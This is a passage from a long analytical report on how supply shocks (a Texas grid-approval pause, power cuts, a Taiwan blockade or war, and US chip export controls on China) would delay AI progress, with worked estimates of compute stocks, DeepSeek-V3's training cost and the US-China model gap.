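A pause in approvals slows the addition of new compute but doesn't reduce what is already running. Data centres already operating in Texas kept their power in August, and their users had no reason to notice the pause. The pause delays a site only if approval is the last thing it is waiting for. A finished site due to switch on in August is delayed for as long as the pause lasts, while one that still needs a year of construction may not be delayed at all.

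The effect on models comes later. Suppose a developer planned to start a training run at a new Texas site in August 2026, and that training, testing and preparing the release would take six months. The model would have been ready in February 2027. If the site isn't approved until mid-December, the model won't be ready until mid-June 2027.

A power cut, by contrast, stops chips that are already running but doesn't delay the production of new ones. A curtailment order, by which a grid operator makes large electricity customers reduce their demand during an emergency, has the same effect if the site lacks enough backup power. People using the AI lose service within minutes unless the company can serve them from another data centre. Training suffers less, because developers regularly save copies of a model during a run and can resume from the latest one.

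Delaying a 100-megawatt site for four months loses as much computing as switching off a one-gigawatt site for 12 days. Customers would notice the outage at once, but the only visible effect of the delay might be a later model release.

### How the shocks compare

| Shock | Speed of onset | Buffers | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | Days | Weeks or months of stock, then helium that other industries would have used | Fast for most of the supply if the strait opens; three to five years for the damaged plant |
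| Memory | Several quarters | DRAM meant for phones and PCs; less memory per AI chip | Two to three years for a new fab; after 2030 on SK Hynix's forecast |
| Texas pause | Immediate for approvals, months for compute | Running data centres and sites elsewhere | Approvals can resume in a day, but clearing the backlog takes longer |
| Power cut | Seconds | Backup power and other data centres | Usually hours or days |

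Shocks that came on faster did not do more harm. Helium supply fell by a third within days, but chipmakers needed only a fifth of the world's helium and could outbid most other users. Their stocks gave them time to arrange new supplies. The memory shortage developed slowly and visibly, but AI companies couldn't avoid it because they were the main cause of the growth in demand.

The helium buffer also has limits that the events of 2026 did not test. A second large loss, such as an accident at the Wyoming plant, would hit chipmakers while the strait was still closed and suppliers were already drawing on their reserves. In theory, the world could lose most of its helium supply before chipmakers ran out, but only if hospitals, laboratories and arms makers gave up their share and there were enough containers to ship it to Asia.

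Delays from different shortages can overlap. In the spring, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis said there weren't enough chips to fill the data centres under construction. If a site has to wait four months for chips, a four-month wait for power at the same time adds no further delay. The Texas pause may therefore have done AI developers little harm in 2026, but the same pause would do much more harm in a year when chips and memory were plentiful.

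## The loss of Taiwan's chip production

A Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan could stop most of the factories that make AI chips at once, whereas the upstream shocks of 2026 left chip factories running. Existing data centres would keep working, so AI progress would slow rather than end. Under the two models of a compute cut, a 20-month halt in deliveries of new chips would leave developers 9 to 15 months behind schedule when deliveries resumed. If the fighting destroyed the factories, the delay would probably be two to four years.

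### Quarantine, blockade and war

China could interfere with chip exports without an attack by imposing a quarantine. It would claim the right to inspect shipments to and from Taiwan, and its coast guard would stop selected ships. Planes might have to declare their cargo or land in China first. Bloomberg Economics, which published Taiwan scenarios in February 2026, treats a quarantine as a milder form of blockade. Chips would arrive late, and China could choose which shipments to let through.

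In a full blockade, China would try to stop nearly all ships and planes. Finished chips couldn't leave, and the fabs would run short of imported materials and fuel. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks. A blockade would also trap most half-made chips on the island. Fabs that had stood idle might need months to resume exports after the blockade ended.

War would add physical damage. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial sites, so even precise strikes might hit fabs. Cyberattacks could cut their power and water, and engineers might refuse to work under siege. Fighting would also disrupt ports in Japan and South Korea, where much of the rest of the chip industry is.

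| Scenario | Chip exports from Taiwan | Loss of world economic output in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Late, with some shipments held back | No separate estimate; 0.2% for a general rise in tension |
| Blockade | Stop | 5.3% |
| War between the US and China | Stop, and fabs may suffer damage | 9.6% |

Bloomberg Economics assumes that the blockade and the war each last a year, to make them comparable. It thinks a real blockade would end much sooner, and that a war might plausibly last a few months.

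It gives both a low probability for now. Traders on the prediction market Manifold were more worried, putting the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, according to the forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, which suggests the first figure may be a bit high. The post mainly criticizes AI forecasters for usually imagining a war over Taiwan as a fight about AI. China has other reasons to attack, so a war could come well before either government cares much about advanced AI.

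### What would be left without Taiwan

In 2024 Taiwan had 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones, according to the figures Bloomberg Economics uses. Larger percentages usually describe TSMC rather than Taiwan. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* puts TSMC's share of leading-edge chips at over 90%, and the think tank Defense Priorities put it at 92% in 2022. Taiwan's share is probably lower because the world total includes Intel's and Samsung's capacity, even the part they use for their own products. The loss of AI chips would be much greater than 62%, since TSMC makes nearly all of them and has most of its advanced fabs in Taiwan.

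TSMC's largest group of advanced fabs outside Taiwan is in Arizona. The table shows their status in December 2026, from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and their processes, from Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. A lower number after the N means a newer process, and A16 is newer than all the N processes listed.

| Arizona plant | Process | Status |
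|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | In mass production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 | Production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 | Production due by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | N2 and A16 | Under construction |
| Fifth fab | Not stated | Construction began on 4 December; no production date |
| First packaging plant | – | Early construction |

Arizona could therefore supply only what one fab can make in late 2026. TSMC doesn't publish that fab's output. Allcom's *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans*, apparently a copy of a 2022 article, puts planned output at 20,000 wafers a month, about a fifth of the capacity of one of TSMC's largest fabs. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)*, also a weak source, puts actual output between 10,000 and 30,000.

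At 20,000 wafers a month, the fab could make the dies for roughly 12 million H100s a year, if each wafer holds about 60 dies of that size and 50 of them work. That would be between a tenth and a fifth of the computing power that AI companies would normally expect to receive in 2027, depending on how fast the stock of computing power grows. AI companies could get this much only if all the fab's other customers gave up their share. Apple alone expects over 100 million chips from the fab in 2026, and AMD makes server processors there.

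Even this supply would stop at first for lack of packaging. TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia and sends chips from Arizona to Taiwan for it, according to Mint. Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* reports that the company is also building one of the world's largest packaging centres in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan. Packaging was already scarce, so other suppliers would have little spare capacity. Intel, TSMC's main rival in packaging, could take over some of the work, but it would have to adapt its process to chips designed for TSMC's.

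### How long the existing chips would last

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's published growth rates of 2.6 to 3.4 times a year, that stock would reach about 39 to 51 million by the end of 2026, but if deliveries stopped completely, it could only shrink.

Estimates of how fast chips fail differ widely. Shilov, a writer for Tom's Hardware, extrapolated a failure rate of about 9% a year from the hardware faults in 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training. Some of those faults may have been repairable, which would make the true loss smaller, but he expects chips to fail more often after their first year. He also reports that an unnamed Google architect expected chips in busy data centres to last only one to three years.

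The blogger Goedecke argues that AI chips can last longer than three years. The Summit supercomputer ran over 27,000 Nvidia V100 chips from 2018 to 2024, and he found no sign that its operators had to buy a second set. Supercomputer operators may run their chips less hard than AI developers do, but six years of service is hard to reconcile with a general three-year limit.

According to SiliconANGLE, the three largest cloud companies had settled by 2023 on spreading the cost of their servers over six years. That accounting period is a poor guide to how long the hardware physically lasts. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. If they couldn't buy newer chips, they would keep the old ones running.

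The next table gives the stock of chips relative to its size when production stops, which is set to 1. The last column assumes that every chip fails at exactly three years old.

| Years since the stop | Planned stock | Frozen stock as a share of plan, no failures | With 9% failing a year | If all chips last exactly three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 29% | 27% | 28% |
| 2 | 11.6 | 9% | 7% | 6% |
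| 3 | 39.3 | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

For the first two years, chip failures would matter far less than the lost growth in compute. Even if chips last only three years, 72% of the original stock would still be working after two, because most of it was new when deliveries stopped. Failures would become a serious problem in the third year if the Google architect's estimate is right, because none of the original stock would be left by the end of that year.

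The plan may be too ambitious, since few people expect the stock to grow 39-fold in three years. If the planned stock instead multiplied by 2.5 each year, it would grow 15.6-fold. A stock that stopped growing but had no failures would then be at 6.4% of plan after three years. Arizona's dies, if they could be packaged, would also more than replace the chips that fail. At a failure rate of 9% a year, the world would lose around 4 million H100-equivalents in the first year, and Arizona could add at most 12 million.

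If the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing, a few developers could still expand by renting more of the existing chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents. A developer with a tenth of the world's AI chips could double its compute three times before it ran out of chips to rent, which would take 18 months at OpenAI's recent pace. Its access to those chips would depend mostly on Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which Epoch AI estimates owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. Google and Meta train their own models, so they could keep their chips instead of renting them out.

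### What the two models imply

In both models, software keeps improving on a fixed number of chips, though more and more slowly. In the first, training compute stays flat, so capability improves only as fast as software does. In the second, the developer keeps using the same chips to train its best AI model further, so the developer falls behind more slowly.

The table shows how far a developer would fall behind schedule in each case. It assumes that compute had been growing 3.4-fold a year and software efficiency 3.5-fold, that β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) is 1, that no chips fail, and that AI does none of the research.

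| Length of the stop | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 months behind | 4 months behind |
| 20 months | 15 months behind | 9 months behind |
| 2 years | 18 months behind | 12 months behind |
| 3 years | 28 months behind | 21 months behind |

The first model fits a developer that trains each new AI from scratch for about the same length of time. The second fits one that can keep improving the same AI for years. Developers do some of both, so the actual delay is probably between the two columns. The choice of β matters less here than it did for the tenfold cut, since lowering it to 0.5 reduces the delay after three years by only about two months.

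The difference is bigger if AI systems do much of the research. The full version of the second model includes this, so its result depends heavily on when the war starts. In its simulations, a freeze from 2029 delayed the developer far less than one from 2027. If AI can already do most of the research when chip deliveries stop, progress can continue for some time without new chips.

### Would a war delay advanced AI by years?

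How far AI developers would fall behind depends mainly on whether the fabs survive. After a three-month blockade, intact fabs might be exporting normally within a year, and developers would be only months late. Replacing destroyed fabs would take much longer. TSMC's head, C.C. Wei, expects a new fab to need one to two years to reach mass production after the two to three years of construction, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026). Under the table's assumptions, a three-to-five-year stop in production would leave developers about two to four years behind.

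That estimate could be too low, because the first new fabs wouldn't restore all of Taiwan's output. Every chipmaker would also want lithography machines from ASML at the same time, and many of the engineers who know how to run the most advanced processes live in Taiwan.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a much worse forecast, that the world's microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. This seems too pessimistic in 2026. Based on the figures in Bloomberg Economics' study, 38% of the most advanced logic capacity is outside Taiwan, and one fab in Arizona already makes chips more advanced than anything available in the early 2000s. But the fabs outside Taiwan depend on Taiwanese materials and packaging, so some of that 38% would be lost too.

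### Could Samsung and Intel fill the gap?

Samsung and Intel are the only other companies that make leading-edge chips. The same forum post cites an estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC's technology. Matching TSMC's production volume would take longer.

AI companies use only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies, and fabs outside Taiwan can make more than three times that many. If Taiwan's production were lost, AI companies might therefore get most of the dies they need by outbidding other buyers, without waiting for new fabs. The two studies behind these figures may define "advanced" differently, but the margin is wide.

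Chip designers such as Nvidia couldn't quickly switch to Samsung or Intel, because each chip design works only with a specific manufacturing process. Nvidia would have to adapt its designs to the new process, order new masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and wait while the factory's engineers learned to make the chips with few defects. Those factories would also have contracts with existing customers, and packaging would remain scarce throughout.

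Samsung's help is also much less certain in a war than in a blockade. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cut South Korea's economic output by 23%, partly because of shipping disruptions. South Korean factories make much of the memory that AI chips need. Intel's American fabs would be safer, although China might attack them with cyberweapons. Samsung and Intel would therefore probably shorten a delay of several years, but they couldn't keep it under a year.

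### Who would lead afterwards

Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, warned in 2021 that if China absorbed Taiwan, America might go from "two generations ahead to maybe two generations behind" in chip technology. For AI, the existing stock of chips also matters, and the United States has most of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a worldwide dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

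If deliveries stopped, the United States would at first keep this five-to-one lead. If the American stock stayed flat and China's grew by half each year from domestic chips, China would catch up in four years. If China's stock doubled every year, it would take a little over two. Chips from Arizona would slow this down if someone could package them. The forum post suggests, very tentatively, that the United States might keep a good part of its advantage, because China also gets much of its compute from Taiwan and the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China in a war.

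A long war would therefore threaten the American lead more than a short one. The lead could also shrink without damage to the fabs if China used a blockade as a bargaining tool. The United States might agree to loosen its export controls, or even give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML, in return for an end to the crisis. A government that didn't expect much from advanced AI might consider this a small concession.

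### Could China capture working fabs?

If China took over TSMC and kept it running, Chinese developers would no longer be short of chips. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason argue that China might then overtake the United States in AI. They assume that skilled engineers would keep working and foreign suppliers would keep delivering.

Defense Priorities considers both unlikely. The fabs depend on ASML's machines and many other inputs from the United States and its allies, which could stop supplying them. Chinese occupiers would also struggle to keep TSMC's engineers and use their knowledge. The think tank favours American restraint over Taiwan, so it has a reason to play down the danger, but its argument about inputs still holds because ASML has no rival.

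Taiwan could make its fabs even harder to capture in working order. Yadav and Reason doubt that it would blow them up, because this would ruin the economy, hurt morale and probably not deter China. They think sabotage is more credible, since workers could damage photomasks or other delicate equipment. Advanced lithography machines may not run properly for even a day without specialists, so evacuating those specialists is another option. But someone would have to identify them and get them off the island during an invasion.

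The fear that China could seize Taiwan's fabs and keep them running therefore seems overblown, at least for the first few years. The likelier outcome is that everyone loses the fabs' production. The weakest assumption behind this view is that foreign governments would keep sanctions in place. Yadav and Reason expect sanctions to hurt everyone involved and be difficult to maintain, and China might restart some production if it could eventually buy parts again.

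### Stockpiling before a feared cut-off

If developers expected a blockade, they would want more chips beforehand but would struggle to get them. On 4 December 2026, Wei joked to TSMC's customers in Arizona that he had no more wafers to share with them. When production is already at its limit, one company can build a reserve only if others receive less.

Storing finished AI chips would rarely make sense, because an installed chip survives a blockade just as well as a stored one and does useful work in the meantime. The exceptions are spares for chips that fail and chips that have no power yet. At normal growth, one month's deliveries are about a tenth of the existing stock, so a reserve of one month's deliveries would cover roughly the first year of failures at Shilov's rate.

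Even a successful rush to get chips before a war would gain developers little time. If fear of war somehow raised deliveries by 20% for a whole year, the stock at the end would be 14% larger, equal to only five or six weeks of normal growth. Developers could gain more by starting their largest training runs early, because a run that already has its chips can finish after deliveries stop.

Governments have prepared mainly by moving production. About 20% of TSMC's capacity could be outside Taiwan by 2028, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026). The City of Phoenix says Arizona will have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for N2 and newer processes once the company finishes all its announced fabs. A war in the early 2030s should therefore do less damage to AI than one in 2027.

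Preparing for a war over Taiwan can also affect whether it happens. The think tank Defense Priorities warns that American efforts to deter China, such as a military build-up, may convince Beijing that its chances are getting worse and that it should attack sooner. New fabs in Arizona are less threatening than weapons, and Defense Priorities recommends them. But they will take years to finish, and until then the world will depend on Taiwan almost as much as before.

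## China under chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China. These controls target only Chinese developers, whereas a war over Taiwan would cut off the chip supply to every developer at once. The controls are the longest real-world test of how skilled developers cope with less compute than they want.

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. With about a tenth of the compute, they should be well over a year behind. The gap is smaller because Chinese developers never lost as much compute as the export controls were meant to deny them, and because they could learn from American models.

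### The rules and the chips they left

The October 2022 rule banned exporting chips to China that combined fast calculation with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its H100 and sold it there as the H800, which calculates about as fast as the original. A year later the US government closed that loophole by limiting calculating speed regardless of link speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's calculating speed but slightly faster memory.

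| Date | Change in US policy | What Chinese companies could still buy from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on chips with both fast calculation and fast links | H800 |
| October 2023 | Limit on calculating speed, whatever the links | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Almost nothing for AI; Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge |
| July and August 2025 | Licences for the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue | H20, though the Chinese government discouraged purchases |
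| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | H200, for approved companies |
| November 2026 | Limits on chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Nothing new from the Hopper generation, since Nvidia stopped shipping |

The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so the January rule offered Chinese developers a much better chip than the H20. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers, an American laboratory had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25% tariff. Ten Chinese companies won approval, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

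Few of the chips arrived, because the Chinese government restricted imports to help its own chipmakers. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Their combined computing power was roughly a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

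### Ways around the rules

Some developers bought chips before the first export rule. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the AI company DeepSeek, had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s by then. But a stockpile soon falls far behind what rivals are buying, as with the frozen stock of chips in the Taiwan case.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. American officials have accused DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot of training on Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company may import. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study whose researchers found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models and interpreted them as signs of training on Blackwell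 chips. The patterns can't show whether those chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

Renting chips abroad was probably the bigger route, and it was mostly open until November 2026. According to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*, which relays a TechCrunch report, leading Chinese developers had found access to Blackwell chips outside the country. The rule of 16 November restricts sales to data centres that would give Chinese companies such access. The investment bank Jefferies expects it to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in sales the following year. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were about $10 billion a year, so if Jefferies is roughly right, Chinese companies would have got several times as much compute from foreign data centres as from legal imports. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

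Domestic chips have filled much less of the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper that argues for tighter controls, cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese factories can't get ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and can't yet make high-bandwidth memory in large amounts. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for programming Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

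### DeepSeek-V3, worked through

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model that came close to the best American models and reportedly cost $5.6 million to train. Many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to check the cost.

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides part of the model into many small networks and sends each token to a few of them. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, and DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

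6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. The main training run took about 54 days, at 3.7 days per trillion tokens, and used 2.66 million chip-hours. Later stages brought the total to 2.79 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.58 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

The number of GPU hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied ordinary scaling formulas to V3 and predicted about 2.5 million hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100 hours to train and performed about as well or worse. Llama uses all 405 billion weights for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and this accounts for nearly all of the elevenfold difference in hours.

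The H800's slow links between chips mattered less than the US government had hoped. DeepSeek limited how many servers each token could be sent to, and scheduled the remaining traffic to run while the chips were calculating. These fixes worked because the 2022 rule had not required a cut in the chips' calculating speed. The H20, which calculates much more slowly, would have been much worse for the same job.

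The $5.58 million covers only the rent for one successful run, not the earlier experiments, the staff, or the later training that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1. Renting the same cluster for a year at that price would have cost about $36 million, and DeepSeek had to hold its chips for much longer than the final run. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, put the training cost of his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. Sonnet came out six months before V3, and if software efficiency rises 3.5-fold a year, six months of progress alone would cut the cost of an equally good model by almost half. V3 was still a few times cheaper than American models of its day, though not a hundred times cheaper.

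### What made up for the missing compute

Epoch AI's database shows how little training compute the leading Chinese models used afterwards. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
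| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

DeepSeek's training compute rose by about a quarter in a year when the largest runs elsewhere would normally have grown fivefold. This is partly because, as in the second model of a compute cut, V3.2 continues the training of V3 instead of starting again. Even Kimi K2.5 used less than a third of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-4 almost three years earlier.

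Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using about an eleventh of the compute. Normal software progress of 3.5-fold to tenfold a year would have cut the compute needed by a factor of two or three in that time, so something else must explain the remaining factor of four to six.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three explanations. One is that Chinese researchers invent better algorithms because they have to. DeepSeek has produced several, but American companies run more experiments, pay more and have made most of the big discoveries, so Epoch AI doubts that algorithmic innovation favours China overall. Another is copying. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months. But copying takes time, and American companies can also read DeepSeek's papers.

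The third and most convincing is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, which is about the size of the unexplained factor. It doesn't take much data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude against the company's wishes, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has made a similar accusation against Moonshot.

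Distilled models may also perform better on tests than in use. A model with 7 billion weights distilled from R1 kept 95% of R1's score on a set of mathematics problems but only 69% on graduate-level science questions. Some of Kimi's unexplained efficiency may therefore be an artifact of the benchmarks used to measure it.

### Evidence of delay

DeepSeek released V3 seven months after V2, but took another sixteen months to release V4, in April 2026. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that one cause of the delay was an attempt, encouraged by officials, to train R1's successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training runs kept failing, even with Huawei engineers on site, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. R2 missed its planned May 2025 release.

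The shortage only partly explains this delay. DeepSeek tried Ascend under political pressure, and the same report mentioned slow data labelling. The delay does show that a developer can't always swap one chip for another, even if their specifications are similar. A training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks, so unreliable software can ruin it, whereas a fault while serving users usually makes a few requests fail.

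Chinese executives have complained about compute shortages for years. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said "Money has never been the problem for us" and blamed the chip bans instead. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes him alongside Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud business, who in May 2025 called the lack of graphics cards and computing resources the most severe problem. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said the gap with the United States may be widening.

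These statements deserve some weight because they are awkward for the people who made them, since Chinese officials and state media prefer to call the controls futile. But a company that is behind its competitors also has a reason to blame its chips.

### How large the gap is

Most estimates express the gap as the time since American developers had a model as good as the best Chinese one. Epoch AI uses its own capability index, and its *Open-weight models* page adds a result for cyber skills. Two government bodies run their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute reports its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reports its results in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The programmer yaroslavvb uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis in *How far behind is open-source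 AI?* (2026). *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) gives the range that American AI leaders and officials had relied on.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with closed models on a general index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The best open-weight models with the best closed ones | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
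| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | The best Chinese models with the best American ones | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, partly on unpublished tests | 8 months |
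| Axios, before July 2026 | No single test | 6 to 12 months |

Open-weight models are models whose weights anyone can download. The best are mostly Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a fair estimate of the gap between China and the United States. It isn't exact, because some Chinese models are closed too, including some of Alibaba's best.

Epoch AI's four-month estimate resolves uncertainty about the scores in favour of open models. An open model counts as level with an older closed one if it wins in at least 5% of statistical resamples. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the gap grows to six months. The same study found an average gap of 8 points on the index, which American developers take six or seven months to gain at their normal rate of 14 to 16 points a year.

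The estimated lag between Chinese and US models also depends on the date it is counted from. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. Epoch AI would count from the last day GPT-5 was the best model. In its data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro clearly passed GPT-5 in November 2025, so the same result would put V4 Pro about five months behind.

The measured gap depends most on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, some of them unpublished, and found wider gaps. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics contest, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes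 that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

How a model compares with its rivals can depend on the task. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, users of the comparison site Arena preferred it to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for building web pages. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

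All these tests exclude models that American companies have built but not released. Six to eight months is probably the best estimate for general capability, since it allows for the bias in public benchmarks.

### Serving users with fewer chips

The April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 affected serving models more than training them, because the chip's fast memory made it good for generating chatbot answers. It calculated slowly, so it was much less suited to processing the long inputs that agents use.

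Since then, developers have had reason to use Huawei's chips for serving and keep their Nvidia chips for training, as DeepSeek reportedly did. Efficient models also help. In AISI's tests, tasks that both models could solve cost $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $12.50 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. This comparison overstates DeepSeek's cost advantage because Opus was an expensive model. CAISI found that V4 Pro was between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, depending on the benchmark.

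Releasing the weights also moves some of the serving to other people's chips. CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on rented H200s and Blackwells, which DeepSeek couldn't legally have imported when the model was released without a licence, if at all. This way, a developer with little serving compute can reach users worldwide, though it earns nothing from most of them and so has less to spend on the next model.

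Tencent told investors in November 2025 that its capital spending would be lower than planned because the supply of AI chips was limited. The company had the money and the customer demand to spend more, so its statement is some of the clearest evidence that the controls were holding a Chinese company back.

### Whether the controls worked

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites DeepSeek-V3 to argue that even the most effective hardware controls can't completely halt progress. The small gap between Chinese and American models in 2026 seems to support this. But Anthropic says the gap is small only because of loopholes and distillation, and that without controls China could have caught up with the US or overtaken it. Anthropic has an interest in making this case, since it competes with Chinese developers and has long lobbied for tighter rules.

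If Chinese developers would at best have drawn level without the controls, as Anthropic's argument assumes, the controls can't have set them back by more than today's gap, which CAISI puts at eight months.

In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese AI companies, especially startups, to limited capital as well as export controls. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, and the two companies could hardly have matched that even without the controls.

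Compute still matters despite the small gap. If compute were the only input and grew between 3.4-fold and fivefold a year, a developer that always had a tenth of its rival's compute would be about 17 to 23 months behind. The observed gap is less than half of that. Distillation and copying probably account for much of the difference, but both depend on another developer reaching the frontier first, so they couldn't make up for a shortage that hit every developer.

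The controls probably slowed Chinese developers by some months and had a larger effect on how many users they could serve. That is less than supporters of the controls hoped for. Anthropic (2025) told Congress that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6, and no estimate from 2026 puts the lead back at 18 months.

The rule of November 2026 could provide better evidence of whether controls work, because it restricts the rented capacity that earlier rules didn't cover. If compute kept Chinese developers close to the frontier, those that relied on foreign data centres should start to fall behind with models released from about mid-2027, after at least six months of training. Developers with their own chips in China should lose less. If the gap on unpublished tests stays the same for both groups, the case that controls don't work will be much stronger.

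The result could be harder to interpret if, in the same months, the Chinese government let in the 600,000 H200s or American companies found a way to stop distillation. If only distillation stopped, and the gap widened without any change in compute, the widening would show how much Chinese developers had gained from American models.

The effect of the controls may also change over time. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes Anthropic for assuming that transformative AI will arrive by 2028 and that only actions before then will count. If it takes much longer, a few months' lead in 2026 will matter less than whether the controls push China into building a chip industry that no longer needs Nvidia. Anthropic sees little sign of that so far. Epoch AI doesn't expect the gap to narrow much for two or three years and is much less sure about what comes after.

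## Running out of human-written text

Text may become scarce for all AI developers around 2028, since they train largely on the same public web. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the amount of web text grows about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year. Export controls, by contrast, left Chinese developers short of chips but not of text.

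This shortage is unlikely to be sudden. Most AI chips are less than a year old, so a halt in deliveries quickly affects developers. Most text is much older, so if people published nothing new for a year, developers would miss only about 3% of the stock. Developers face a bigger risk of losing access to existing text, for example when websites block them.

### Why larger models need more text

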